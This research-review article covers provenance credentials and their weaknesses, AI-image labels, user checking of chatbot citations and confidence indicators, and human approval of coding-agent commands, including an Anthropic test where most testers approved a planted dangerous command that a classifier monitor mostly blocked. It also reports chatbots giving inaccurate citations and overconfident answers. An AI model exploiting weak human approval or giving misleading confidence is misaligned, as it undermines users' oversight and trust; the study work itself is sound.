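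In one example, a photographer managed to sign an AI image with a Nikon Z6 III camera. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, so checking software should have stopped accepting it. Months later, a certified checker from Adobe still reported the signature as valid. Another certified checker reported it as invalid, and neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. The standard makes checking for revocation optional because of privacy concerns.

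The researchers also replaced the timestamp on a signed picture without the checkers detecting the change. They changed the location recorded in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which leaves the location unprotected so that people can remove it later. A picture from an Arizona government pilot program passed the check in January 2025 but failed it a year later, although nobody had altered the file.

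Young and colleagues present the coalition's certification program as a source of trust in these products. Golaszewski and colleagues reply, in effect, that certification relies largely on what companies report about themselves and doesn't include a review of the companies' code. The January 2026 version of the standard included some of their suggestions, but the April version addressed none of their remaining concerns.

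Someone who only wants to pass off an AI picture as real seldom needs such tricks, because a screenshot removes the evidence. The flaws matter more where credentials are supposed to show that a photograph is real, as in a newspaper or a courtroom.

### What to show the viewer

Even an accurate credential can mislead people if a site displays it badly. For example, the allies of a politician photographed taking a bribe could use an AI tool to erase a speck from the background of the genuine photograph. The tool would truthfully record that someone edited the picture with AI. If a site then showed only an "AI" mark, the politician could dismiss the photograph as a fake. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack and recommend that sites show which part of the picture changed, with a small copy of the original, so that viewers can see how trivial the edit was. An attacker can also present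 an AI image as a camera photograph by removing its marks and signing it with a stolen certificate.

The Microsoft team examined 60 combinations of results that a site might get from checking credentials, watermarks and a database of similar-looking pictures. Only 20 justified high confidence. The team advises sites to show the public only high-confidence results and to leave the weaker ones to forensic investigators, who know how such evidence can fail.

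This should reduce false alarms, but the team left user testing of displays to later studies. It would also leave most pictures unmarked for now, since few files carry credentials. Much therefore depends on how people interpret unmarked pictures.

### A prompt to think, or a verdict?

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) tested how people judge labeled and unlabeled pictures. In April 2025, 1,354 people from the United States and the European Union each looked at 24 social media posts with a picture and a caption, and said whether they believed the caption's main claim. Twelve of the claims were true and twelve were false, and in each group six posts had an AI image and six had a human-made one. The AI images accompanied, for example, a false claim that a migrant mob had stormed a hospital in Birmingham and a true claim that Lady Gaga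 would appear in the series *Wednesday*.

The researchers divided the participants into three groups. The first saw no labels. The second saw the words "AI-Generated" on every AI image and nothing else. The third saw labels that were wrong for two of the six posts in each set, so some AI images had no label and some human-made images had one.

This design can distinguish two ways labels might work. If a label prompts people to think about whether a claim is true, they should judge labeled posts more accurately, and perhaps the others too. If they instead take the label to mean that the claim is false, they will disbelieve labeled posts and believe unlabeled ones. Their accuracy will then rise for false labeled posts and true unlabeled ones, and fall for the rest. The table compares these predictions with the changes in accuracy in the two groups that saw labels.

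| Post | If labels prompt thought | If labels serve as verdicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | Rises | Rises | Rose |
| True claim, AI image | Rises | Falls | Fell |
| False claim, human-made image | Rises or stays the same | Falls | Fell |
| True claim, human-made image | Rises or stays the same | Rises | No clear change |

Three of the four results fit the verdict explanation, and the two drops in accuracy contradict the other explanation. Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with labeled AI images and 82.1% of those with unlabeled ones. But when labels were used, participants also doubted more of the true claims with AI images and believed more of the false claims with human-made images, which AI labels don't cover.

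The group with faulty labels rejected fewer of the false claims with AI images, and accepted more of the true ones, than the group that saw only correct labels. This would be expected if people simply followed the label, since a third of the AI images in the faulty-label group were missing theirs. With human-made images, the differences between the two groups could be due to chance.

The researchers also calculated each participant's sensitivity, written d′. It measures how well someone tells true claims from false ones, whatever their general tendency to believe or doubt:

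d′ = z(share of true claims believed) − z(share of false claims believed)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity is 0 for someone who believes true and false claims equally often. It averaged 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Given how skeptical participants were overall, 0.47 corresponds to believing about 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones, and 0.41 to believing about 40% and 25%. The difference is tiny and only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), so it's weak evidence that labels did harm. But if labels had made people think harder, sensitivity should have gone up.

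Half the labeled posts in the experiment were true, so people couldn't improve their overall accuracy by assuming that labeled posts were false. That assumption would probably be right more often in a real feed. Most news organizations don't yet illustrate stories with realistic AI images, so a labeled picture of a news event is probably more likely than not to accompany something false or misleading. The assumption still wouldn't help people with genuine photographs that someone has cropped or taken out of context, which remain a common form of misinformation.

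Participants were also poor judges of whether the labels were correct. In the group where every label was correct, 67.3% said they had noticed AI images without a label, and 48.9% said they had noticed human-made pictures labeled as AI. The figures were only slightly higher in the group with faulty labels, at 72% and 52.8%. The question may have prompted some of these answers, but they suggest that most participants couldn't have caught a wrong label by looking at the picture.

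Even so, 75.7% of those who saw labels wanted them on real social media. In focus groups before the experiment, one participant explained the labels' appeal: "So you don't have to question yourself whether something is real or not." That is a good reason to want help judging what is real, but the labels only show how a picture was made.

### What labels do to belief

Earlier results had looked better for labels. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans one post each, with or without a label. All the labels reduced belief in the post's claims. In the first of two experiments, "AI-generated" reduced it by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect, and "Manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a label that mentioned AI and warned that the image could mislead reduced belief by 0.34. The plain AI label had little effect on whether people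 said they would share or like the post.

Every picture in these experiments was both AI-generated and misleading, so any increase in doubt counted as an improvement. The experiments couldn't show whether labels would also make people doubt true posts. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested text headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. Participants took "AI-generated" to mean that AI had produced the whole story, not that the story was false.

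People can also confuse the credibility of media with the credibility of the provenance indicator attached to it. Participants did this when Feng and colleagues (2023) tested indicators modeled on C2PA's, according to Höltervennhoff and colleagues' summary of the study.

According to The Debrief, researchers showed more than 400 people science posts and found that an AI label made misinformation seem more credible and correct information less credible. The result for correct information fits the other studies, but the result for misinformation conflicts with those by Wittenberg, Altay and Höltervennhoff and their colleagues. Their samples were all much larger, so the misinformation result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

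Labels may not change how persuasive an argument is. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans messages about public policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. In *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, Hedrih (2026) reports that the messages shifted people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author. Most participants believed the labels, but it may have been reasonable to ignore them, because an argument can be equally good whoever wrote it. A photograph's value as evidence, however, depends on how it was made.

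### Trust in whatever has no label

The greater belief in false claims with human-made images resembles the implied truth effect, which Pennycook and colleagues described in 2020. They found that when some false headlines carried a fact-checker's warning, people put more trust in the false headlines without one, apparently because they assumed these had passed a check. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect persisted even when researchers explained the labeling policy to participants.

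Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, looked for the same effect with AI labels. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six of them with AI images, and asked whether the events in the pictures had really happened. For two of the three groups, they labeled three of the six AI images. The labels made those images seem less authentic by about 0.27 standard deviations. They also made the unlabeled pictures seem more authentic, but only by about a fifth as much. This slightly improves people's judgment of real photographs, but it also slightly raises the risk that they believe an AI image the platform has missed.

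Other studies found no spillover. Altay and Gilardi saw none among headlines, according to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, who suggest that text and pictures may mislead people in different ways. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) tested a different kind of spillover, in which doubt about one article spreads to other things. In that study, 3,861 British adults read an article about a universal basic income. An AI label lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, but people didn't become more worried about misinformation in general or less supportive of the policy. Of these studies, only this one drew its sample at random from a national population, but each person read just one article, so it couldn't test whether people trust unlabeled articles more when others carry labels.

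Spillover may also depend on whether people think about the other content they are seeing, which in a social media feed is a mixture of human and AI work. The EEG study's review of earlier work mentions an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues that used Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by people. Telling participants that AI had written a profile reduced their trust in it only when they believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles.

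Together, these studies suggest that trust in unlabeled pictures probably rises slightly. The amount of harm depends on how many AI pictures the platforms fail to label.

### How many labels reach the feed

In the experiments, researchers asked people to examine a post with the label in plain view. On real platforms, the label may be missing or hidden where few people look.

The research group AI Forensics examined top search results on TikTok and Instagram in three European countries in June 2025 (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025, *AI-GENERATED ALGORITHMIC VIRALITY*). About half of the AI content they found on TikTok carried a label, compared with 23% on Instagram, although the Instagram figure covers only 13 posts. Instagram's label didn't appear on its website, and in the app it was often behind a second click.

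*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent audit, examined Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September 2026. In September, the researchers uploaded 17 realistic pictures and videos from ten popular AI tools, for 59 uploads in total. A day later, the platforms had automatically labeled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

| Platform | Uploads labeled | Share |
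|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 82% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 59% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 41% |

This should have been an easy test, because 15 of the 17 files still carried signals such as C2PA credentials or watermarks and nobody had tried to hide them. The results were still better than in a similar test earlier in 2026, cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues, in which YouTube labeled about half of the uploads, TikTok a third and Instagram 14%. When the researchers downloaded their files again, most of the original signals had disappeared, apart from those that OpenAI's and Google's own tools could read. If someone saved one of these files and posted it elsewhere, the next platform would often have fewer signals to check.

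In late August, the researchers had also searched the platforms for topics such as war, floods and elections. They examined 400 of the resulting posts by hand and identified 43 as deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) had a platform's AI label. The true share with labels may be lower, because the researchers counted only posts with clear signs of fabrication and may have missed the best fakes. Five posts in which they found no clear signs had an AI label. The deepfakes in their sample, including some found through searches about AI, had a median of 160,000 views.

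Not every label is easy to see. Among all the labeled posts collected, 60% of Instagram's labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible, and the rest appeared only in the post's description. All of the labels on TikTok and X were directly visible.

About 11% of the 400 posts were deepfakes. Excluding labeled posts would reduce the share to roughly 8%, which suggests that a missing label gives people only slightly more reason to trust a post.

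Missing labels also limit how much good labels can help. At the rates in Höltervennhoff's experiment, about 179 of every 1,000 people who see a false claim with an unlabeled AI image believe it, compared with 151 if the image is labeled. If only a third of such images are labeled, the number is about 170. This estimate is rough because the participants were looking for false claims, unlike people scrolling through a feed. More of those people may believe a false post without a label, which would leave a label more room to help, but fewer may notice the label.

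### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026, though systems already on the market had until the start of December to comply. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain its two main duties. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can detect. Those who use AI to make deepfakes must visibly disclose this, but the law exempts individuals acting in a purely personal capacity, who may make many of the deepfakes on social media. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

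These duties fall on the makers and users of AI systems. Social media platforms come under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest ones to reduce risks such as those to elections and public security. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do so, which means labels aren't strictly compulsory for platforms, although the European Commission's guidance on elections recommends them. In July 2026 the Commission published guidelines on what counts as a deepfake under the AI Act. A picture can qualify without resembling a particular person or event, as long as what it shows could plausibly exist and viewers could wrongly take it as authentic or truthful.

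China's rules are broader. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, since September 2025 the rules have required all AI-generated text, audio, images and video to have both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The rules also penalize removing labels and labeling human-made content as AI-generated.

California will require large platforms to detect and display provenance data from January 2027, and from 2028 new cameras and phones sold there must let users attach such data to what they record. Young and colleagues worry that platforms may display older kinds of metadata that anyone can edit. They also worry that if signed photographs become common, people may start to distrust images without credentials, including genuine footage of atrocities from witnesses who had no device that could sign it.

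More detailed labels might help people judge a picture's origin separately from its truth. LeeYouk and Karahalios built an experimental feed in which creators could explain how and why they had used AI and mark the parts of an image that AI had changed. Fifteen viewers used the feed to assess posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They consulted the explanations, but when they approved of a disclosure, they didn't always trust what the picture showed. The sample was too small to establish that the extra detail made the difference, and the explanations take far longer to read than a two-word label.

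## Do people use the citations and confidence indicators in AI answers?

A numbered citation in a chatbot's answer is a passive indicator, like a padlock or an AI label, but it also links to a page that should support the answer. To check a claim, readers have to open the page, find the relevant passage and compare it with what the chatbot wrote. A confidence indicator, such as the words "85% confident" under an answer, takes only a second to read but provides no evidence.

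### How often people open the sources

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates use nine AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, to answer questions such as why leaves change color in the fall. The researchers told the students to study each answer and judge its accuracy, but said nothing about the references. The rates at which students hovered over references or clicked on them were highest with ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students' average satisfaction was still above 4 out of 5 for most of the systems.

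Poor references didn't seem to put the students off. The researchers had separately graded 1,517 references from the nine systems on relevance, accuracy and three other qualities. The average total ranged from 15.48 out of 20 for ChatGPT to 11.65 for Hunyuan-TurboS. Qwen's references scored lowest for accuracy, at 2.27 out of 4, but the students also accepted its answers without checking them.

We can't learn much about the public from twelve students answering someone else's questions. It's also unclear whether the rates are percentages of answers or of references. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so if the 12% is a percentage of references, the students opened about one per answer, which might be a reasonable spot check.

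Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) recorded the ordinary web browsing of 900 consenting American adults in March 2025. Google displayed an AI summary for 18% of their 68,879 searches. When people saw a summary, they clicked on one of its sources in 1% of visits.

The 1% is approximate. The researchers counted only the first three sources in each summary, and they reran the searches in April to collect the summaries, so some people may have seen different sources. But they may have overcounted some clicks, because if a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, they counted a click on it toward the summary. Even if they missed four out of five clicks, the true figure would be only 5%.

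People were also less likely to click on ordinary search results when there was a summary (8% of visits, compared with 15%) and more likely to stop browsing (26%, compared with 16%). *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) found that these differences remained after accounting for the wording of the search and each person's habits. The study was observational, so it couldn't show that the summaries caused the differences. Many of the searches may also have been about things nobody would bother to check.

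### Why a click may not be a check

People clicked far more in a field experiment at The Washington Post, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*. In October and November 2024, 37,561 readers searched the newspaper's archive. Some got ordinary search results, while others got the same results below an AI answer that cited up to five articles. The AI answers raised the share of searches that led to a click on a cited article by 14 percentage points. Without AI answers, that share must have been close to zero, since those readers saw no citations.

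People visit a newspaper's website to read its articles, so these readers had a reason to click even if they believed the answer. Clicks on the ordinary results fell by 21 points, which suggests that many readers were reaching articles by a different route. Lee and colleagues note that a reader may click for more detail, to fill a gap or to verify something. A click alone doesn't show which reason the reader had.

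A click on a source sometimes seems to be a sign of satisfaction. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) analyzes how people used Asta, a set of AI tools for scientific research. Users clicked on links in at least 15% of the reports from one tool. In another, the click-through rate was 5.5% for reports an AI judge rated high in quality and 3.8% for those it rated low. If people mainly opened sources because they doubted a report, we would expect more clicks on the low-rated ones. The researchers treat clicks as a measure of success, partly because users who click are more likely to come back.

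The number of clicks also depends on the layout. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), 372 people wrote essays with a chatbot that showed each of them about 26 citations. They clicked to look at a source 4.5 times on average when its details were hidden until they clicked, and 1.2 times when they could hover over the citation instead. A low click rate can therefore understate how much people read, although even 4.5 clicks is few for 26 citations.

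### What happens when people open a source

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether sources help by having 308 people answer eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw answers from "Theta", a fictional AI. The researchers didn't tell them that Theta was wrong half the time. Half the answers came with three links, and half came with a paragraph of explanation.

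Links made people more confident whether or not Theta was right. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, links raised people's confidence in their own answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. One participant wrote that answers with sources felt more credible.

But links also made people somewhat more accurate. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, people still answered correctly 31.8% of the time if there were links, compared with 21.8% if there were none. Adding an explanation removed most of this benefit. When a wrong answer had both links and an explanation, as chatbots' answers often do, people answered correctly only 23.1% of the time.

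Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one for each of the four answers that had sources. The table shows how often people gave the right answer.

| | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No sources provided | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Sources provided, none opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| Sources provided, at least one opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

People who opened a source tended to answer more accurately, but when Theta was wrong, 63% of those who opened one still got the question wrong. Kim and colleagues had found that the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. But a relevant page may not contain the exact fact needed, and some people may only have skimmed it. The researchers had also picked questions that most people got wrong without help, so Theta's wrong answers probably seemed plausible.

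As with the bank's security picture, people drop out at each step. Of every 1,000 wrong AI answers with sources, people opened a source for about 250 and then gave the right answer for only about 90 of those. Opening a source may help less than the table suggests, because people chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful anyway.

People also took longer on a question when they opened a source, averaging 2.11 minutes compared with 1.08 when they didn't. If a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time and opening a source helps as much as it did here, a user would spend about 160 extra minutes opening sources for each additional mistake caught. By Herley's reasoning, most people would be right not to check the answer to a trivia question, but checking the dose of a medicine could be worth the time.

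Citations in real AI answers can also be worse than the ones in this experiment. Liu and colleagues, cited by Kim and colleagues, evaluated popular AI search engines and found that inaccurate citations and unsupported statements were common. A reader who trusts an answer because it has citations gets no warning of these errors.

### What people say about their checking

People report checking much more often than these figures suggest. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. 94.7% said they verified chatbots' answers some of the time, 3.9% said they never did, and 1.4% said they always did. The most common methods were searching online, reviewing the AI's sources and seeing what other people had said online.

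This is consistent with Pew's 1%. Someone who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully say she sometimes checks, but if everyone did the same, researchers would see checks on only 2% of answers. Pew also didn't count searches or conversations with friends as checks. The survey respondents had reason to be careful, since 81% said they had received inaccurate information from a chatbot in the past month.

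*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared how often people opened an AI's sources with how often they said they had read them. In the experiment, 290 people answered medical questions with the help of an AI search engine. Depending on the group, they clicked on a link in 31% to 35% of tasks, but said they had based their answer on their own reading of the linked sources in 64% to 72%. Some may have misremembered or wanted to look diligent, and others may have counted reading the list of links. One participant assumed that the AI's answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it.

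### What "85% confident" means to people

Chatbots could instead tell people how likely an answer is to be correct. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29, all of whom wanted this information. Most preferred a percentage to a label such as "high confidence" because it seemed more exact. But they disagreed about what the percentage measured, and several changed their interpretation during the interview. The table shows how differently people might act on the same number.

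| What "85% confident" might mean | What a user might conclude |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being correct. | About one such answer in seven is wrong. |
| 85% of the answer is accurate. | Some part of this answer is wrong. |
| 85% of the answer comes from the cited source. | The answer is about as good as the source. |
| The AI has already checked the answer. | There's no need to check it again. |

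The last interpretation is the most dangerous because it leads people not to check when they have reason for some doubt. One participant said that a very confident AI must have checked its answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that."

Warren and colleagues then showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot conversation. The chatbot answered a question about caring for a snake plant, calculating the acceleration of a block or taking labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Its answer was either correct or wrong. The wrong answer about labetalol, for example, recommended a starting dose five times too high. Some people saw no indicator, and some saw only icons for the answer's sources. The rest saw an indicator of high or low confidence: a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence in the answer itself, accompanied by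 source icons. The researchers assigned high or low confidence regardless of whether the answer was correct.

After at least 30 seconds with the screenshot, people rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, answers marked high confidence averaged 3.77 and answers marked low confidence averaged 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77, and incorrect ones 3.62. The two effects didn't interact significantly, which implies that people rated a wrong answer marked high confidence about the same as a correct answer marked low confidence.

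Both differences are about a sixth of a standard deviation, so people barely responded to the indicator and could barely tell a right answer from a wrong one. They did no better with sources. Accuracy ratings did not differ reliably between any two indicators, or between any indicator and no indicator.

People might pay more attention to an indicator when they have asked the question themselves and have to act on the answer. People shown the screenshot also couldn't open a source or learn from a single example how reliable the indicator was, though a first-time chatbot user doesn't know how reliable it is either.

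The researchers then revealed whether the answer was correct, after which the type of indicator people had seen no longer made a difference. Their trust in the chatbot rose by 0.45 points if the answer was correct and fell by 1.42 points if it was wrong. A wrong answer reduced trust more if the indicator had shown high confidence. Outside an experiment, people may never learn that an answer was wrong, so they have little chance to correct their view of the indicator.

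### When a percentage is accurate

A chatbot's confidence figures are calibrated if they match how often its answers are correct. For example, if it marks 100 answers "80%", then 80 of them should be correct. If only 60 are, the chatbot is overconfident.

But calibration alone doesn't make the figures useful. Suppose three chatbots each answer the same 100 questions and get 80 right. A user checks every answer marked below 75% confidence, and her checks always work.

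| Chatbot | Confidence shown | Correct answers | Calibrated? | Answers she checks | Mistakes she finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all 100 | 80 | Yes | 0 | 0 of 20 |
| B | 90% on 80 answers, 40% on the other 20 | 72 and 8 | Yes | 20 | 12 of 20 |
| C | 98% on 80 answers, 80% on the other 20 | 72 and 8 | No | 0 | 0 of 20 |

Chatbot A's confidence figures are perfectly calibrated but don't help the user decide which answers to check, while Chatbot B's figures do. Chatbot C's figures separate its better answers from its worse ones just as well as B's, but they are all too high, so she never checks the bad answers. She would do well with C if she knew to check everything below 90%, but she could learn this only by finding out which of its answers were wrong.

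*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) notes that current methods of estimating an AI's uncertainty often produce high confidence even for wrong answers.

Even with chatbot B, 8 of the 20 answers marked 40% are correct. If the user rejects all 20 without checking them, she avoids 12 mistakes but loses 8 correct answers. Highlighting doubt can therefore reduce overreliance (accepting wrong answers) while also making people reject correct ones. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer had both effects. A low confidence figure means that an answer belongs to a group in which many are wrong, but people have to look at evidence to find out whether that particular answer is.

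### "I'm not sure, but..."

A chatbot can also express doubt in words, and people sometimes respond strongly to the wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those introduced by "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% of those introduced by "I am certain it's". These effects are far larger than those in Warren's experiment, perhaps because the phrase was part of the answer and people had little else to judge it by.

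The medical experiment by Kim and colleagues tested such wording on longer answers with links. Participants answered eight yes-or-no questions and could use any resources they wanted. The AI's answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, and half of them were wrong. One group saw the answers unchanged. In two other groups, half the answers began by expressing doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but..."). A fourth group had no AI.

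People who saw the plain AI answers got 63.9% of the questions right. When the answers expressed doubt in the first person, this rose to 72.8%, a statistically significant improvement. When they expressed doubt in general terms, it rose to 67.9%, an increase that could be due to chance. People without the AI did best, at 74.2%, but this AI was wrong unusually often.

The researchers also compared answers with and without doubt inside each group. The table shows how often people were right.

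| Wording | AI right, no doubt | AI right, doubt | AI wrong, no doubt | AI wrong, doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but..." | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| "It's not clear, but..." | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

The researchers added expressions of doubt to randomly chosen AI answers, so the wording did not indicate which answers were wrong. The expressions of doubt helped people when the AI was wrong and hurt them when it was right. Half the answers were wrong and the gains were larger than the losses, so people did better overall.

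The result would change if the AI made fewer mistakes. Let w be the share of doubted answers that are wrong. At the rates in the table, the general wording changes people's accuracy on those answers by

15.2w − 11.7(1 − w) percentage points.

This is positive only if w is more than about 43% for the general wording, or about 26% for the first-person wording. If an AI that was wrong 5% of the time expressed doubt about answers at random, its users' accuracy on those answers would fall by about 10 points with the general wording and 2 points with the first-person wording. But both wordings would help if the AI expressed doubt only about answers like the 20 that chatbot B marked 40%, of which 60% were wrong. These thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions.

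The AI's expressions of doubt led some people to look for evidence. Participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of answers when the AI said "I'm not sure", compared with 23% when it expressed no doubt. Clicks on the AI's links did not clearly increase.

Companies may have a reason to avoid such wording. Participants in the first-person group were less willing to use the system again (2.91 out of 5) than those who saw no expressions of doubt (3.25). One complained that the AI was "very non-committal". People who value a chatbot for its quick answers may prefer one that sounds sure, even if they make more mistakes with it.

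### Marking the doubtful parts

A long answer may contain one doubtful claim among many sound ones, and a single percentage doesn't show which claim is doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues tested more detailed displays on 192 people, who answered eight medical questions with an AI that was wrong on half of them. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. A third group saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a number for each argument. The fourth group saw the answer with uncertain words highlighted in red.

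| Display | Agreed with the AI | Clicked on a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | No significant change | No significant change | 61.7% |
| Each argument | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | No significant change | No significant change | 64.8% |

None of the displays made people reliably more accurate. Highlighting words made them agree with the AI more often. The diagram made them check less, and one person who saw it said the AI had already summarized all the important information. The diagram didn't make people more accurate or save them time, though it should have done at least one of these if it helped them assess the answer without outside sources, as the researchers suggest.

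The displays also differed in how they measured confidence. The figures for the whole answer and for each argument came from asking the AI how sure it was, whereas the highlighting showed how likely the AI had been to choose each word. A word such as "large" can have a low probability just because "big" would also fit, even if the AI is sure of the fact. The experiment therefore can't show whether people responded to the level of detail, the appearance of the display or the quality of the estimates.

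These participants checked far more than Google's users did. The page where they answered the questions included the links and a search panel, and all had at least an undergraduate degree. Even so, the group with no uncertainty display got about a third of the questions wrong. One participant reported verifying everything carefully and feeling very confident, but got half the answers wrong.

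## Do people catch dangerous actions when an AI agent asks for approval?

An AI agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does harm only when someone relies on it. A coding agent, for example, is a program built around a language model that handles requests such as "fix the login page" by reading files, editing them and running commands on the programmer's computer. A command can delete data, and reading a file can expose passwords. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that these effects may leave no trace in the code the programmer reviews afterwards.

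A permission prompt gives the programmer a chance to prevent such harm. The agent shows the command or edit it proposes and waits for the programmer to allow or refuse it. Like a certificate warning, the prompt is hard to overlook, but it appears for routine actions as well as suspicious ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's coding agent in March 2026 asked by default before every file edit and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

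Most people rarely see a certificate warning, but Anthropic says its prompts present developers with "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. A programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company concluded that many users were clicking through by reflex. By contrast, it reported that users rejected 39% of plans, the outlines of proposed work that Claude Code can present before it changes anything.

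A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because most commands are safe. If 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. A reviewer who approved 97% would refuse 30 of every 1,000, at least 29 of them harmless, and the approval rate wouldn't show whether the dangerous one was among the 30.

Users can also reject a plan without having spotted any danger, by choosing "No, keep planning" and telling Claude what they want changed. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. The 39% does show that users read at least some of what Claude Code presents to them.

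Approval rates also leave out prompts that users have switched off. By June 2026, about half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all prompts. The rates don't count other kinds of supervision either. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often.

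### One dangerous command

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. The testers used Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it caused no harm because only the text had changed.

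Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, a separate AI model that reviews an agent's actions before they run, and it blocked 937 (89%).

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check on the classifier. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

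People also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Habituation could explain the decline, but so could tiredness or a wish to finish. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved things quickly. The decline would matter a lot in real work, since a developer who gets 200 prompts in one sitting sees 150 of them after the fiftieth.

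### How far to trust the 13.6%

With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. The design of the experiment is a bigger concern.

The testers weren't risking their own files, and developers who are may take more care, as the bank customers did with their own accounts. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands on their own computers, they would still miss 59%.

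It's also unclear how many testers could recognize a dangerous command. Anthropic describes them as "paid professional testers" in its text, but the term is "paid developers" in a chart caption quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Someone may read a command attentively and still not know what it does. The decline over a session suggests that attention mattered, but about 83% approved the command even early on.

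Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether a few people would catch nearly every dangerous command or many people would each catch one occasionally. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused.

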